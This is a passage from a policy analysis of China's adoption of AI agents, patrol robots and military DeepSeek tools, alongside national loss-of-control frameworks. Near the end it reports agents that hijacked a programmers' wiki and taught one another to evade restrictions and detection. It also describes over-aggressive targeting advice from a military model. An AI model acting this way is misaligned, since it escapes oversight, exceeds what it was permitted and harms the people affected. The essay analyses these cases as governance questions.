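Local governments meanwhile kept promoting OpenClaw. Longgang, the Shenzhen district that had installed R1 within 19 days, announced free installation and subsidies for small companies that used it. The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns* contrasts this with the regulators' warnings. A high-tech district in Wuxi, Jiangsu province, proposed support of up to 5 million yuan (about $727,000) on 9 March, the day before the national alert. As with DeepSeek, local officials had more to gain from moving quickly than from waiting for Beijing.

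The warnings also did not seem to stop official projects. On 23 March, Xinhua's *How China's Shenzhen is transforming into an AI-powered city* (2026) praised the city for its boldness and mentioned OpenClaw pilots in government services. A state news agency would be unlikely to publish this if the central government had just forbidden such pilots. The restrictions seem to have been aimed at employees who installed the program themselves on machines that held official data.

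### Robots beside police officers

Xinhua's article also reports that humanoid robots help with security screening in Shenzhen's subway and patrol the streets alongside police officers. The robots are examples of embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical machine. The Cyberspace Administration of China had encouraged government departments to explore both agents and embodied AI in its October 2025 guidelines.

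How much power a patrol robot has depends largely on what it can do. A robot that walks a fixed route and plays safety messages has less influence over the public than the software that routes complaints, but one that can pick out a suspect and block his way has more authority than any DeepSeek system that police described in 2025. Xinhua does not report that the robots stopped or restrained anyone, say whether they move on their own or under remote control, or connect them to DeepSeek. The officers beside them could presumably step in.

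The patrols may also be partly advertising, since Shenzhen has a large robot industry. In March 2025 Longgang set up the country's first administration for AI and robotics. Its duties include industrial planning, attracting investment, promoting new uses and managing safety. It therefore has a reason to put robots where people can see them, and it is also supposed to judge whether they are safe there.

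### What military researchers advised and what the army bought

The stakes are highest in the armed forces, where a bad suggestion could kill people. Cheung and Lau found support for DeepSeek at established institutions, including the Chengdu Aircraft Design Research Institute and the National University of Defense Technology. Supporters liked that it needs little computing power, so it could run on a drone that had lost contact with its base. They also thought it could combine radar, satellite and drone data and help commanders respond faster to electronic attacks.

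Researchers at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy considered R1 too large for small autonomous platforms. DeepSeek's V3 seemed more suitable, but it reasoned less deeply and sometimes gave unstable or high-risk tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Cheung and Lau call V3 more compact, but it has as many parameters as R1, so its practical advantage is more likely to be that it answers without R1's long written reasoning. Defence institutes also found that response times varied, results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and the tests were too small to support firm conclusions.

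Others feared that an enemy could tamper with open models, or that "black-box" chains of decisions would weaken human oversight and make it hard to establish who was responsible for a death. Institutions that supported DeepSeek wanted military testing to confirm its advantages and oversight to preserve human authority.

Support for DeepSeek and concern about its risks sometimes came from the same researchers. Cheung and Lau cite one conference paper for both DeepSeek's energy savings and ways to deal with its security risks, and one article on drones for both the model's strengths and its weaknesses. In both, the researchers wanted to use DeepSeek and were listing what the army would have to fix first.

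When an officer must approve each target, an over-aggressive list is bad advice that the officer can reject. If a drone acts on the list after losing its link to the officer, nobody can correct it, and the result is a loss of control. But supporters thought DeepSeek would be most useful in situations such as a broken link, so an army that always required human approval would give up part of that advantage.

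Some supporters recommended "federated verification", in which several parties presumably check the model, along with watermarks to trace its output and stricter checks on users' identities. These measures could help keep intruders out, but they would not stop an authorised model from choosing too many targets for an authorised user.

Military purchases are a better guide to what the army did, but an incomplete one. Over about six months in 2025, dozens of notices on the army's procurement platform explicitly asked for tools based on DeepSeek. The platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, so these were a tiny share of roughly 4.5 million. The small share is weak evidence about caution, because an army buys far more ordinary supplies than AI and may keep its most sensitive contracts secret.

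Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Cheung and Lau examined. One of the largest went to 100 Trust, whose defence contracts are for AI hardware. That hardware could control a weapon only if someone installed software for that purpose. Cheung and Lau do not report whether any contract required a person to approve targets. The contract notices therefore show that the army was buying while its researchers were still asking for better tests, but not whether buyers followed the advice about human authority.

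China's diplomats have urged caution about military AI at the United Nations to prevent strategic miscalculation and arms races, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). These dangers come from countries misjudging or competing with each other, and would exist even if AI systems always followed instructions.

### Loss of control in national documents

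Chinese officials did name loss of control as a danger, most clearly in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the document kept the 2024 version's warning about AI "vying with humanity for control". The framework called for people to keep the final decision at critical stages. It also proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

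The framework would also grade risks by how intelligent a system is, what it is for and how widely people use it. This is close to what the narrow version predicts, since more capable systems in more serious work would face stricter treatment.

But the framework does not bind government offices or anyone else. The official announcement, which appears in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, describes it as a technical document of the national standards committee. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn parts of it into standards fairly quickly, and ten days after its release the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks. The CAC was also behind the October guidelines for government departments, which came out 25 days after the framework, but they do not call for departments to install circuit breakers.

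Rules specifically about agents followed on 8 May 2026, when the CAC and two other central agencies issued "implementation opinions". These call for a clear boundary between decisions only the user may make, those that need the user's permission, and those an agent may make alone, with the user always having the final say. The full text, in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), also calls for tools that detect, block and reverse an agent's improper actions.

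This comes closer to limiting delegated authority than anything in the October guidelines, but it leaves others to decide where the limit is. It also protects the user, who may not be the person most affected. If a police force uses an agent to look for suspicious behaviour, the user is presumably the officer or the force. The officer would keep the right to overrule the agent, but the rule would not help the person the agent flagged.

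When the opinions came out, an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China said in its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) that agents' autonomy and high permissions had brought risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and "behavioral loss-of-control". The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong*, can mean that a machine fails to work as intended or that people can no longer manage it. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, found no established definition of the word for AI in Chinese writing. The official could have meant an ordinary malfunction, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder.

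The May opinions also encourage agents to help with administrative approvals, examine evidence in court cases and recognise abnormal behaviour for public security. They encourage using embodied agents in security inspection. For sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide which uses to permit and may require filing, testing and recalls. Low-risk uses, including "office work", can rely mainly on self-assessment. Futian's permit agent could arguably count as either sensitive or low-risk.

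The table compares these documents with the warnings about OpenClaw.

| Date | Document or action | Main dangers named | Force over government offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Many, including AI competing with humans for control | None |
| October 2025 | Guidelines for government models | Leaks, false answers, attack, forbidden content | Guidance without penalties |
| March 2026 | Emergency team's OpenClaw alert | Attack and leaks | Advice |
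| March 2026 | Notices to agencies and state companies | "Security" | Orders to those who received them |
| May 2026 | Opinions on agents | Leaks, unauthorised actions, loss of control, misuse | Mostly a plan for later rules |
| September 2026 | State security ministry's article on agents | Agents evading human restrictions | None |

The documents that discuss loss of control most openly place few or no direct duties on government offices. The only outright bans came in notices that cited security and whose full texts are not public.

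The last entry is the clearest official warning about agents that were already in use. The Ministry of State Security described a group of OpenAI agents that took over a German programmers' wiki in May and June 2026 while carrying out test tasks. They posted more than 10,000 messages, shared answers and taught one another to get around restrictions, according to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026). The ministry thought people might still be able to contain one agent that crossed a line, but that large numbers of agents teaching each other to avoid detection had already breached AI's safety boundaries, and it called for stronger safeguards. However, its example was American, and a security ministry has other reasons to publicise an American company's failure.

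### Fear of the agent or fear of the hacker

Central authorities reacted more sharply to OpenClaw than to R1. Some offices banned OpenClaw about four months after its release, while Beijing took almost nine months to issue guidelines on government models and never told offices to stop using DeepSeek. Greater autonomy may be part of the reason, but the two programs differ in other ways. DeepSeek was Chinese, and data bureaus usually installed it on a government network. OpenClaw came from an Austrian developer and had weak default settings, and employees could put it on their own office computers.

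Futian's agents help separate these explanations, because they had much of OpenClaw's autonomy without most of its other problems. A Chinese company had adapted the software, the district had chosen it, and it ran on the government network. State media praised the system in the same month as the bans, and the May opinions encouraged similar uses. If officials had mainly feared autonomy, they would probably have been slower to welcome Futian's version. The comparison isn't conclusive, since no central agency is known to have examined and approved Futian's system.

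As with DeepSeek's safeguards, limits on an agent's permissions help against several dangers, so it is hard to tell from them which one officials feared. Many Chinese experts seem to think such limits are enough. According to Geopolitechs, they think the more catastrophic scenarios assume "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions", when people can cap an agent's computing power and spending or shut it down. Officials may believe that the danger is real but that they can keep it away from the systems they use, which would explain how they can write about AI competing with humanity and still encourage agents in government.

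The weakness of this view is that an agent becomes more useful as its permissions grow. Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, made a related point in spring 2026 at a discussion in Washington where Tegmark also spoke. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* includes a transcript of his remarks. He said that loss of control depends first on whether people hand decisions to AI, and he saw "no reason why we should give the decision to these weapons". He said it then depends on whether people can recognise when to intervene, which gets harder as AI works faster. A supervisor in Futian who receives a finished analysis of a month's complaints already has a mild form of this second problem.

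Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who spoke at the same event, said China acts quickly, accepts some gaps and corrects the rules later. He said regulators avoid heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public interest. This approach works well for mistakes that people can notice and reverse, such as a wrongly refused permit, but it is much riskier for a system that could prevent its own correction, the danger that Framework 2.0 describes.

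On this evidence, the caution of 2026 looks mostly like ordinary concern about secrecy, attacks and reliability. Some officials also seem worried about uncontrollable AI, but there is little sign that this slowed government use of the agents available so far. The narrow version could still be right about systems with more power than Futian's. A better test will be which uses regulators permit in policing and other sensitive sectors, and whether they refuse any because people might be unable to stop the agent.
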